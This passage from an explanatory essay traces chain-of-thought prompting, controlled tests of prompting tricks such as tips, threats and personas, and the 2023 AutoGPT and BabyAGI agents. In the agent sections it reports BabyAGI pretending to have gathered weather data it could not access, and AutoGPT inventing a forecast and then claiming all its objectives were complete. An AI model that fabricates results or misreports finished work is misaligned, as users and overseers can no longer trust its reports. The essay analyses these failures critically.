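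| Measuring the gain from one general instruction | Kojima and colleagues | May 2022 |

GPT-3 users therefore found the prompting trick about 18 months before Google. In the January 2022 version of their paper, Wei and colleagues nonetheless claimed to be the first to use prompting to get models to reason step by step. They cited the paper that credits the GPT-3 users, but only to show that results are sensitive to the wording of prompts. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with the scratchpad paper, which had already tried prompting.

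A later version drops the claim of priority from its discussion of related work. The discussion, which continues in an appendix, names the scratchpad paper as perhaps the closest work on executing programs. It does not mention the GPT-3 users, or Reynolds and McDonell, who are still in the list of references. By ordinary academic standards, these omissions are a failure to give credit.

It is not evidence of copying, though. The idea more likely reached the Google paper from earlier work at Google. Maarten Bosma was an author of both the scratchpad paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and Wei and colleagues thank at least three other scratchpad authors for discussions. They also say their work grew out of older research on training models with written rationales. Somebody in the group may have seen the 2020 posts, but nothing in the papers shows it. Gwern says the idea was rediscovered repeatedly,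 first by EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open models, and then by several academic teams.

A serious objection to crediting the players over Google is that the players had only anecdotes. If a model gets a problem right 20% of the time and a player gives it up to five attempts, the player will see a right answer 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), and people post their successes. A human guide can also give away part of the solution. One reader of Robertson's post warned that the most popular examples would be those where it was hardest to see how much work the human was doing.

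These problems make the 2020 posts useless for estimating how often the method worked, but they do less damage to the claim that it could work at all. A model would rarely get a three-digit product right by luck, so a correct chain of steps leading to one is decent evidence of an ability, provided the human did not supply the steps. Wei and colleagues later measured how well the method worked. The first version of their paper reports that GPT-3 gained about as much from written steps as Google's own model did, so the players had been right about GPT-3, though they had not proved it.

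The gamers who used GPT-3 did not invent written reasoning for machines, since researchers had already trained models on written solutions in 2017. But those models wrote rationales because they had been trained on them, and the GPT-3 users found that a model with no such special training would do the same if the prompt called for it. The closer laboratory work, by Cobbe's team and Nye's, came out more than a year after the users' discovery.

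The argument about Google also leaves out OpenAI, which had the most reason to know. The players were using its model, so if a laboratory missed an ability in its own product, it was OpenAI. Gwern writes that nobody predicted the effect and that users found it after the release, but Gwern did not work at OpenAI and could not know what its staff had tried. OpenAI had published poor arithmetic results without mentioning a way to improve them. It also gave Reynolds and McDonell access to GPT-3, for which they thank the company, so it was helping outsiders explore the model. The most one can say is that users brought out an ability that OpenAI had not shown in public and quite possibly did not know about.

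### From the prompt into training

The laboratories then trained models to write out their reasoning without being asked. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that paying people to write enough worked solutions for training could be too expensive, and suggested that synthetic data might solve this. A model that can already reason a little when prompted can produce the data. Its builders collect its solutions, keep those that reach the right answer, and use them for training. Gwern wrote that training on such data had become standard by 2023 and accounted for large gains in capability.

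OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) describes how a user would give the model a competition mathematics problem and see it pause for a dozen seconds, with lines of "thinking" scrolling past, before the answer appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and published a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the kinds of working that led to right answers become more likely. Nobody has to write out steps for the model to imitate. Over many rounds, it can learn to write much longer working than a prompt would have drawn from GPT-3, and to go back and correct itself.

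Reisner's word "just" is wrong here. GPT-3 with the best prompt in the table above still failed more than half of a set of grade-school problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Players could discover for the price of a game that writing out steps helped, but the 2026 result took training that only a well-funded organisation could carry out. Such a model already thinks step by step without being told to.

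## Controlled tests of users' prompting tricks

Users shared many tricks besides asking the model for steps, such as offering it a tip, threatening it, telling it that a career depended on the answer, casting it as an expert, or telling it to take a deep breath. Much of this advice was based on someone having seen it work. Testing a trick properly means asking the same model the same questions many times, with and without the trick.

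### Saying please

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested politeness in *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of a series from the Wharton School. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that make up GPQA Diamond. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". They asked each model every question 100 times with each prompt.

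GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two prompts on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Chance can't explain gaps that large, because even if the model were right half the time on every question, noise would make the largest of 198 gaps only about 20 points. Over the whole set, the effects mostly cancelled out. The researchers counted the questions that each model got right at least 51 times, at least 90 times and all 100 times. Only one of the six comparisons between the two prompts showed a significant difference, a small one in favour of "please".

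Someone who tries "please" on one question, even a hundred times, can find a large and repeatable effect that doesn't carry over to the next question. Nobody knows why the effect varies by question.

Telling the models how to format their answers did help. When Meincke and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 trials fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1. The share that the models got right in at least 51 trials barely changed. The instruction made the models more consistent, but it didn't help them with questions they usually got wrong.

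### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

Researchers got the idea of offering models a tip from a social media post, according to *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024). The broadest test of promised pay is *Artificial Effort* (2026), by Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, economists at the University of Bergamo. They gave 23 models eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles, with 20 tries at each. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. The models averaged 68.6% when the prompt promised 50 cents per correct answer, 68.1% when it ruled out payment and 68.5% when it did not mention money.

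The promise often changed a single model's score on a single task by up to 10 points, but that is only two answers out of 20, and scores fell about as often as they rose. Every model could already do addition, which left no room for improvement there, but average scores were only 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros in a grid.

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. The test had 50 questions, so the difference was two answers. In a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the 50 questions again and got 82.6% and 82.2%. They also tested 570 questions from MMLU, adding threats to destroy the model and flattery about its wisdom. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

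| Model | No prefix | Threat | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 60.5% |

Threatening a model is more likely to worsen its answers than to improve them. Threats clearly hurt two of the cheaper models and helped one model by about a point. Similarly, in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts scored below neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons across GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, although none of Gemini's differences was statistically significant.

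Emotional appeals produced the most impressive early result. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts, and claimed a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) re-examined the paper's own figures in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* and found that the study had tried 11 appeals and emphasised the best one, while the average relative gain over all 11 was 2.58%.

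The EmotionPrompt paper also offered an explanation, based on measuring how much each word contributed to the output of a small open model. Positive words such as "success" contributed a lot. This suggests that the words influenced the output, but not that they made it more accurate.

Vaugrante and colleagues then ran their own test on six models with 750 hand-checked questions. Emotional appeals raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1%. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put sentences expressing six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a DeepSeek model scored 95.0% with no added sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one. They also tried stronger wording on medical questions, and it did not help.

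Emotional wording may still help slightly if it is matched to the question. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, using training questions with known answers, and it produced modest gains more reliably than any fixed emotion. A user in a chat window has no such program and can't tell which emotion suits a given question.

### Expert personas

Giving a model a persona, such as that of an expert, did not improve accuracy on average in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and Logeswaran, 2023), which tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions. An expert persona might be expected to help because experts write differently from other people and a model continues text in the same style. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers picked the best persona for each question after seeing the answers, but their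 attempts to predict that persona often did no better than a random choice. Luck could account for much of the rise, because a model that is right half the time has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries, whatever the personas are.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that personas lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU. On MT-Bench, which grades free-form answers out of ten, long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 points on extracting information from text and lowered them by 0.65 on coding. Personas are therefore a reasonable way to get a particular style of answer, but they are a poor way to get a correct one.

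*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) ran the reverse experiment, giving reasoning models roles with limited abilities, and found that a role alone did not stop them from solving problems beyond that role's abilities. This suggests that expert roles are unlikely to add ability. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that personas had a lasting effect on how models followed instructions, but their effect on reasoning tasks was close to noise in a 14-billion-parameter model.

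In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B gained 8 to 13 points with each of ten personas, while another model lost 5 or 6 points with each. Because all ten helped Llama, the personas' expertise can't be the reason. The prompts more likely had something else in common that suited this model. If so, they did draw out ability it already had, but by accident.

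### How a useless prompt can win

Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, and 1,000 users who each saw it fail ask again, this time promising a tip. If the promise does nothing, about 300 of them will still get a right answer. Those 300 have a before-and-after comparison to post, while the other 700 have nothing worth sharing. None of the users has tried asking again without the tip.

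A test on 100 questions is safer, unless somebody tries many prompts. For example, a model might always get 50 of the questions right, always get 20 wrong and have an even chance on each of the other 30, so its true score is 65%. Suppose a user runs the plain prompt once and then 20 new prompts once each, and none of the new prompts has any effect. Each new prompt still has a 12% chance of beating the plain one by 5 points or more, and there is a 57% chance that at least one of them does.

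If the user runs every prompt ten times and compares the averages, that chance falls below 0.1%. But the user needs new questions to rule out a prompt that just happens to suit these 100, as "please" suited some of the questions in the Wharton test, because repeating the runs can't show this.

Automatic searches for better prompts run into the same trouble, and their authors have measured it:

- In one run of the search method in *SPLICE* (2026), the winning prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on the questions used to choose it and by 0.1 on fresh ones.
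- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates that the best of nine equally good prompts will typically look 2.6 points better on 100 questions. The winner in its own experiment had gained 1.3.
- Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

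The advice to take a deep breath came from an automated search at Google DeepMind. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes the search program, OPRO, which shows a model earlier instructions with their scores, asks it for better ones, scores those and repeats. The search produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" when one version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote the instructions, and a sentence recommending "a little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach" when GPT-3.5 wrote them. In both cases, OPRO scored the instructions by how well another version of PaLM 2 did with them. The best prompts beat human-written ones by up to 8% on GSM8K and up to 50% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

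Gains of that size are probably not just luck. But the sentence also asks the model to work in steps, so the gains are not evidence that mentioning a breath matters. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) cites later work in which OPRO's results depended strongly on the model running it. Users who copied the sentence into ChatGPT were relying on scores from PaLM 2, a different model.

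### Asking for steps

There is much better evidence for asking a model to write out its steps. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. They also ran their own tests on 14 models, in which as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output.

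Vaugrante and colleagues seem to contradict this, since "Let's think step by step" changed accuracy by 0% on average in their test. Part of the reason is that many of their questions needed common sense more than calculation. The two teams also used different baselines. In their own tests, Sprague and colleagues measured the effect of writing out steps by comparing it with prompts that demanded an immediate answer. Vaugrante and colleagues measured the effect of asking for steps, because their baseline let the models answer as they liked. By 2024 many models wrote out steps without being asked, so the request added little.

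In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to GSM8K prompts with three models from 2024. The phrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 67.3% to 81.4%. Without it, Llama sometimes gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. The gains were smaller for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, which rose from 83.8% to 86.1%, and for Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 88.6% to 90.9%. The older method of showing worked examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score to 74.2% at best. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style of the examples distracted the model from the problem.

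Asking a model to work in steps is the clearest case of elicitation among these tricks, because it gave large gains, many teams reproduced them, and people could predict which tasks would benefit. It is also the trick that laboratories built into their models, a change that *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes as turning reasoning from a prompting problem into a training problem. Because the trick worked well enough to be built in, users now gain less from asking for steps themselves.

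Users can still try to influence how long a reasoning model thinks. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), in a passage covering GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, recommends telling models to "think hard". It describes ChatGPT miscounting a list of references after less than 5 seconds of thought, then counting correctly in a new conversation after about 400 seconds. The advice is plausible because longer thinking gives a model more computation, but two conversations are weak evidence, similar to the evidence that started the tipping craze. The guide also cites research in which explicitly asking reasoning models for steps lowered their scores on tasks from cognitive psychology.

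Prompts that give the model information about the task have remained more useful. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) had models write 195 Python functions, three times with each prompt. Asking for steps raised the average number of working functions from 68 to 74 for Mistral-7B. The average fell from 79 to 76 for the newer and far larger Mistral-Large, and from 83 to 81 for GPT-4o, but these drops are small enough to be noise. Adding two examples of the function's inputs and outputs instead raised the average to 89 for Mistral-Large and 85 for GPT-4o. The examples showed what each function should do, which the model could not have learned from its training.

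## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: how they worked and how they performed

In spring 2023, two people outside the AI laboratories released AutoGPT and BabyAGI. The user entered a goal, and the program then prompted a model repeatedly, using each answer to decide what to ask next, so the user didn't have to write each prompt. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* dates the release of AutoGPT's code to 30 March and of BabyAGI's to 2 April. AutoGPT soon became one of the most talked-about software projects in the world, but its users completed very little work with it.

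### BabyAGI's to-do list

BabyAGI's author, Yohei Nakajima, is a partner at a small venture capital firm. Fortune (2023) reports that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run an entire company by itself. According to Fast Company Middle East, Nakajima based the program on a personal routine of starting each day with the first task on a list, adding new tasks along the way, and reordering the list at night.

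Nakajima told Fortune that investing was the main job and that GitHub, the site where programmers share code, was new territory. The blogger thezvi, in *On AutoGPT*, adds that GPT-4 wrote the code. Nakajima described a first version on Twitter on 28 March. The version on GitHub had 140 lines, of which 105 were code and the rest were comments or blank. It repeated four steps:

1. Take the first task off the list and ask the model to do it, given the overall objective.
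2. Store the result.
3. Show the model the objective, the result and the remaining tasks, and ask it for new tasks.
4. Ask the model to put the whole list in order.

LangChain, a widely used library for building programs on language models, soon had its own version of BabyAGI. Its *BabyAGI User Guide* includes the code and a sample run whose objective was to write a report on that day's weather in San Francisco. The first task was to make a to-do list. The model wrote four items, then turned them into five tasks over the next two prompts, starting with gathering data on the day's temperature range.

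The model could not look up the weather because this version of BabyAGI had no tools. It nevertheless replied that it had gathered the data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The list then grew to nine tasks, including researching historical weather patterns. For the next task, checking current conditions, the model gave a temperature of about 65 degrees and a range for the day of 60 to 70. The run ended because LangChain had limited it to three rounds. The program had called the model nine times without writing a weather report.

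The code explains much of this, because the prompt for ordering the list tells the model not to remove any tasks, and nothing in the program checks whether the objective has been met. The list never empties if each finished task leads to more than one new task on average, and in the sample run, finishing one task added five.

The memory also didn't give the model its earlier results. Before each task, the program searched for the most relevant stored results but put only the names of their tasks in the prompt. When the model checked current conditions, its prompt mentioned a finished task about the temperature range without giving the range, so the model made up another one. The guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

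### AutoGPT's thoughts and commands

AutoGPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, gave the model tools. The user chose a name and a role for the agent and entered up to five goals. The scaffold then added a long set of instructions, part of which *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) preserves as of 19 April. LangChain's *AutoGPT*, a rebuilt version with fewer commands, prints a complete prompt. This prompt tells the model that its short-term memory is limited to about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files. It also tells the model to work without the user's help, to criticise its own behaviour constantly, and to use as few steps as possible because every command has a cost.

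The model had to answer in a fixed format that a program could read. It first wrote a thought, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of itself and a summary for the user. It then named one command, such as a web search, and filled in the details the command needed. Because the plan came first, it could influence the choice of command, much as writing out steps before answering influences a model's answer.

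The rest of AutoGPT was an ordinary agent loop, except that it paused by default after each turn for the user's input, according to Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*. It filled the remaining space in the prompt with earlier messages, newest first, until it reached a token limit. To retrieve older material, it could search a store of past steps for text similar in meaning to the recent conversation.

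LangChain tried its version of AutoGPT on the same weather report. In the first turn, the model planned a search and issued the command. The search returned a temperature of 54 degrees, the word "Sunny" and some text explaining a website's comfort scale. In the second turn, the model wrote a report to a file. The report gave the correct temperature, but it also forecast a high of 62, a low of 50 and no chance of rain, none of which was in the search result. In the third turn, the model wrote that it had completed all its objectives.

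This run still went better than BabyAGI's, since it produced a partly true report in three calls. But the required self-criticism achieved nothing. Just before inventing the forecast, the model wrote that it needed to make sure the report was accurate. The scaffold didn't check the report against the search result or require the next command to act on the criticism. The machine learning tools company Weights & Biases published a log of another weather task, in which the model wrote only "None" as its first self-criticism.

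### A user's attempt to pick investments

*Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023) is a log of programmer Dan Corin's third attempt at using AutoGPT, in which the task was to manage an investment portfolio. AutoGPT began sensibly with a Google search for the state of the financial market. It looked at the results, searched for the best-performing stocks and funds, and downloaded a Forbes article. Then it repeatedly tried to download the same article. Corin asked it to find some mutual funds worth buying, but it went back to the article.

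Corin restarted the program with the same goals. This time the model wrote a five-point plan that began with analysing the current portfolio and went on to buying and selling, but then chose the command "do_nothing". Corin told it to find some stocks worth investing in. It replied that it first needed to analyse the portfolio, repeated the five points word for word, and chose "do_nothing" again.

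This probably happened because doing nothing added no new information to the prompt. The next prompt was almost the same as the last one, except that it also contained the old plan, and a model is likely to repeat a plan that is already in its prompt. Corin's instruction was the only new material, and it was one line among many.

Corin then asked for something easier, a menu for a dinner party. AutoGPT found an article with recipes. It read websites by querying the text with a specific question, in this case which appetisers were easy to prepare and could be made in advance. The article didn't answer that question, so AutoGPT retrieved nothing from a page that probably contained what Corin wanted.

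Finally, Corin asked for one simple, healthy recipe, saved to a file. AutoGPT searched the same site several times and recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that didn't work. Corin found a similar recipe on the site with an ordinary Google search and concluded that the agent could "do a lot of activities" but couldn't accomplish much.

### What was new about them

By the time AutoGPT came out, researchers and companies had published most of its parts. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023), begun on the day of AutoGPT's release, includes several of the systems below.

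| System | Made by | First public | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | OpenAI | December 2021 | Trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web |
| MRKL | AI21 | May 2022 | Had a model pass parts of a question to tools |
| ReAct | Princeton and Google | October 2022 | Prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and actions |
| LangChain | Harrison Chase | October 2022 | Gave developers ready-made code for linking model calls and tools |
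| Toolformer | Meta and Pompeu Fabra University | February 2023 | Trained a model to decide when to use tools |
| ChatGPT plugins | OpenAI | March 2023 | Let ChatGPT use outside services during a chat |

The most closely related method is ReAct, in which the model writes a thought and then an action, and the scaffold adds the result before the model writes its next thought. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* traces AutoGPT's response format to ReAct. Outside evaluators had also tested GPT-4 as an agent before OpenAI released it in March 2023, so OpenAI knew that people could run the model this way.

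*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) defines an AutoGPT-style agent by five properties. The agent gets only high-level goals at the start, writes out thoughts and criticism before each action, learns to use tools from short descriptions, has a long-term memory, and needs little adjustment for a new task. The research systems had most of these properties separately. AutoGPT combined them in a program that accepted almost any goal and that a hobbyist with access to OpenAI's API could run at home.

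BabyAGI has a somewhat better claim to a new idea, because its model kept creating and reordering tasks with no fixed end. But OpenAI had already tested its model as an agent, so it must have known that a program could call the model in a loop. These dates show at most that OpenAI hadn't yet made this into a product. ChatGPT with plugins still needed a person to write each message, and hobbyists were quicker to offer the public something that kept going by itself.

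### Scores on shopping, household tasks and research questions

Yang and colleagues, two of whom worked at Amazon, published one of the first systematic tests in June 2023. They adapted AutoGPT to two simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent has to search a copy of part of Amazon's catalogue and buy a product that matches a description. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. They compared AutoGPT with smaller models trained for each environment by imitating demonstrations.

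| Agent | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for the environment | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna (a small open model) | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues took this as proof of AutoGPT's potential for practical use. AutoGPT beat the trained model by a large margin on ALFWorld, even though it was allowed fewer steps, but by less than one task out of 50 on WebShop. With GPT-4, it made a purchase in 68% of the WebShop tasks, and nearly two-thirds of those purchases were wrong in some way, so few people would have trusted it to shop for them.

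These environments were also much easier for an agent than the open web. Each offered a limited set of actions, which Yang and colleagues presented as tools with one to three examples of their use. Without examples, the agents did poorly. AutoGPT with GPT-4 did better when the trained model offered its five best guesses at each step, succeeding on 32% of the WebShop tasks. A random suggestion cut GPT-3.5's success rate from 12% to 6%.

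The test didn't include GPT-4 in a simpler loop, so there's no way to tell from it how much AutoGPT's prompts and memory contributed. But the model made a large difference. With the same scaffold, GPT-4 completed more than six times as many household tasks as GPT-3.5. Users' complaints may therefore partly reflect the weaker model, since many people couldn't yet get GPT-4 through the API and, like thezvi, had to run AutoGPT with GPT-3.5.

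*AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a rival framework, reports that the framework's developers tried AutoGPT on MiniWoB++, a set of small web-browser tasks, and found it hard to get AutoGPT to follow the instructions for using the environment.

The most informative comparison came from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023), a set of 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious to answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. One of the six researchers worked for AutoGPT, so a bias against the program is unlikely.

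| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per answer (Levels 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

AutoGPT got 4.7% of the questions right and GPT-4 alone got 4.2%, when each level is weighted by its number of questions. The difference is small, considering that GPT-4 alone couldn't open a web page or a file and had to rely on what it had learned in training. AutoGPT did better on the easy questions according to Mialon and colleagues' table, although they call its performance there disappointing too in their discussion. On Level 2 it got one question right out of 245. It also took longer than a person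 to answer questions.

GPT-4 did better when a researcher chose its tools. For each question, the researcher picked up to three plugins or ChatGPT's mode for running code, and GPT-4 got 14.6% right overall, about three times AutoGPT's score. Mialon and colleagues call this an "oracle" estimate because of the human help, though that help was limited to picking tools before the model started. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AutoGPT's loop, since ChatGPT and the API may have run GPT-4 with different settings. In the terms used earlier, though, AutoGPT didn't elicit abilities beyond the best known method.

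Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's poor results were partly due to the way it called GPT-4, and thought it should be tested again. Agents have since become far better at GAIA questions. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a score of 64.8% for an agent running Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions. Both the models and the scaffolds had changed by then, so it's unclear which caused the improvement.

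### What users reported and what the stars measured

Other people had experiences much like Corin's. A reporter for Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with both programs and couldn't find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Sequoia Capital is a venture capital firm with good reason to look for promising products, yet its *Agents on the Brain* describes agents looping on the same task, or inventing a step and getting stuck on it. It also warns that the repeated calls could become expensive.

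The cost comes from resending the history with every call. If each turn adds 500 tokens to the prompt, sixteen turns use 500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 16) = 68,000 input tokens, which cost about $2 at GPT-4's 2023 price of 3 cents per thousand. By then the 8,000-token prompt nearly fills the standard GPT-4's context window, and each further turn costs about 24 cents, even if the agent only downloads the same Forbes article again.

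At the height of the excitement, thezvi looked for things that AutoGPT had accomplished and found almost nothing. Some users said it was good at market research and faster than using GPT-4 or Bing directly. But its successes were mostly things that GPT-4 and Bing could already do. AutoGPT perhaps reduced how often the user had to prompt them, but it was rather unreliable.

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reports that the project gained 44,000 GitHub stars in seven days. Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project with one click, without installing it, and the star stays there if the person tries the program once and gives up. Stars therefore measure how many developers were interested in a project, not how well it works or how many people use it.

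The scarcity of success stories is better evidence. Users post successes more readily than failures, as they did with prompting tricks. With tens of thousands of developers interested, even a program that rarely worked should have produced many impressive posts. Some people may have kept profitable uses to themselves, and thezvi was writing only a couple of weeks after the release. But the GAIA test seven months later gives no reason to think many successes had stayed hidden.

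### Why the excitement faded

AutoGPT performed poorly mainly because GPT-4 wasn't reliable enough over many steps without a person catching its mistakes. Small error rates compound over a long task, and AutoGPT added few checks to prevent this. Its self-criticism came from the same model that had made the mistake, working from the same information. Most of the goals people gave AutoGPT, such as searching the web for good investments, also lacked anything like a software test that would reveal an error.

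Corin also knew of no way to debug the program except to try new prompts and give it more feedback. Failures usually came from a poor choice by the model rather than a line of code that a developer could find and fix, and the next run might fail somewhere else.

These problems persisted, although it was reasonable at first to think that better scaffolds would soon solve them. In April, thezvi called the loops "easy enough to fix" and expected much better versions within weeks, even without new models, because nobody had tried the obvious improvements. Developers had seven months to try them, on a project with an enormous following, but the AutoGPT version in the GAIA test still answered only one Level 2 question. This shows that the solution was much less obvious than it had seemed, but it doesn't prove that no scaffold could have done better with GPT-4, because AutoGPT was a single design.

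By November 2023, ChatGPT subscribers could also run code, read files and use plugins without installing anything. Someone who wanted a spreadsheet analysed had little reason to set up AutoGPT, wait ten minutes and pay for each call. *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw*, published later in the newsletter robotscooking, describes the episode as an explosion of hype that ended when users found that the agents looped, made up solutions or accomplished nothing useful.

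### The case for the projects

Defenders of the two projects can accept all of this and still argue that they were worth building. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, an entry in a guide to agent software, says that BabyAGI "didn't solve real problems well" but taught thousands of developers how to structure an agent and influenced later frameworks such as CrewAI. The guide doesn't explain where the figure of thousands comes from, but a working example of about 100 lines plausibly taught people faster than a research paper.

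There is firmer evidence that the projects drew more people into working on agents, though they did not make GPT-4 itself more capable. LangChain had rebuilt AutoGPT by 18 April, less than three weeks after its release. Researchers were publishing benchmark results by June, and in November a member of the AutoGPT team helped produce GAIA, a benchmark that later agent developers used to measure their progress.

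thezvi expected that tinkering with programs like AutoGPT and BabyAGI would quickly reveal which things were hard for the model itself and which only needed the right scaffold, and to some extent it did. BabyAGI stored results but then left them out of the next prompt, which a developer could fix by changing a few lines. Getting a model to notice that it had already downloaded an article, and to try something else, was much harder. Some laboratory staff had probably learned this from private tests, but the public logs let anyone see it, including people deciding what to build next.

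### What the projects have become

Nakajima has retired the original BabyAGI. According to the project's later description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, the 2023 program is now in a separate archive as a snapshot from September 2024. The name now belongs to an experimental framework for agents that build themselves. It stores functions that developers write or have a model generate, and it records how the functions depend on each other and what happens when they run. The description warns against using the framework in production and notes that Nakajima has never held a job as a developer. AI Agent Store, a directory of agent tools, still listed it as a research environment in July 2026.

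AutoGPT has become a platform for automating workflows. Techpoint Africa describes an interface where users build automations from ready-made blocks. Users can run AutoGPT on their own computers if they have the technical skills, or join a waiting list for a hosted version. Those who connect the blocks themselves do much of the planning that the 2023 program left to GPT-4.

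## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

AutoGPT scored barely higher than GPT-4 alone on GAIA, but the two setups differed in so many ways that nobody could tell what the scaffold had contributed. A cleaner experiment gives one model the same tasks in two scaffolds and compares the scores. Researchers published many such experiments in 2026, mostly on programming. Scaffolds that worked properly usually scored within a few points of each other. Large differences tended to appear when one scaffold didn't give the model something it needed, such as a tool or enough room in its context window.

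### Why a comparison needs a rerun

An agent that gets the same task twice may solve it once and fail once, because the software picks tokens partly at random and one different command early on can change everything after it. Two equally good scaffolds can therefore get different scores. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) of Shandong University measured how much difference to expect from chance. They reran the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks and counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail.

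Liu and Han took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed the outcome of about six (13%). Most of these changes cancelled out, but a rerun could still move the total by three tasks, or nearly 7 percentage points. Larger sets of tasks reduce this noise but don't remove it. Liu and Han cite work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who ran unchanged setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got scores up to 6 points apart. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, advertises its own scaffold as 2.4 points better than Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model.

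One of Liu and Han's side experiments shows how a useless change can look like an improvement. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had failed 41 tasks, mostly because a reply from the model reached a length limit and broke off. When Liu and Han added an instruction to carry on, OpenCode passed 63% of its attempts at those tasks, but it also passed 59% when they reran it without the change. As with the prompting tricks, most of the apparent gain came from trying again after a failure.

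### Seven models in three scaffolds

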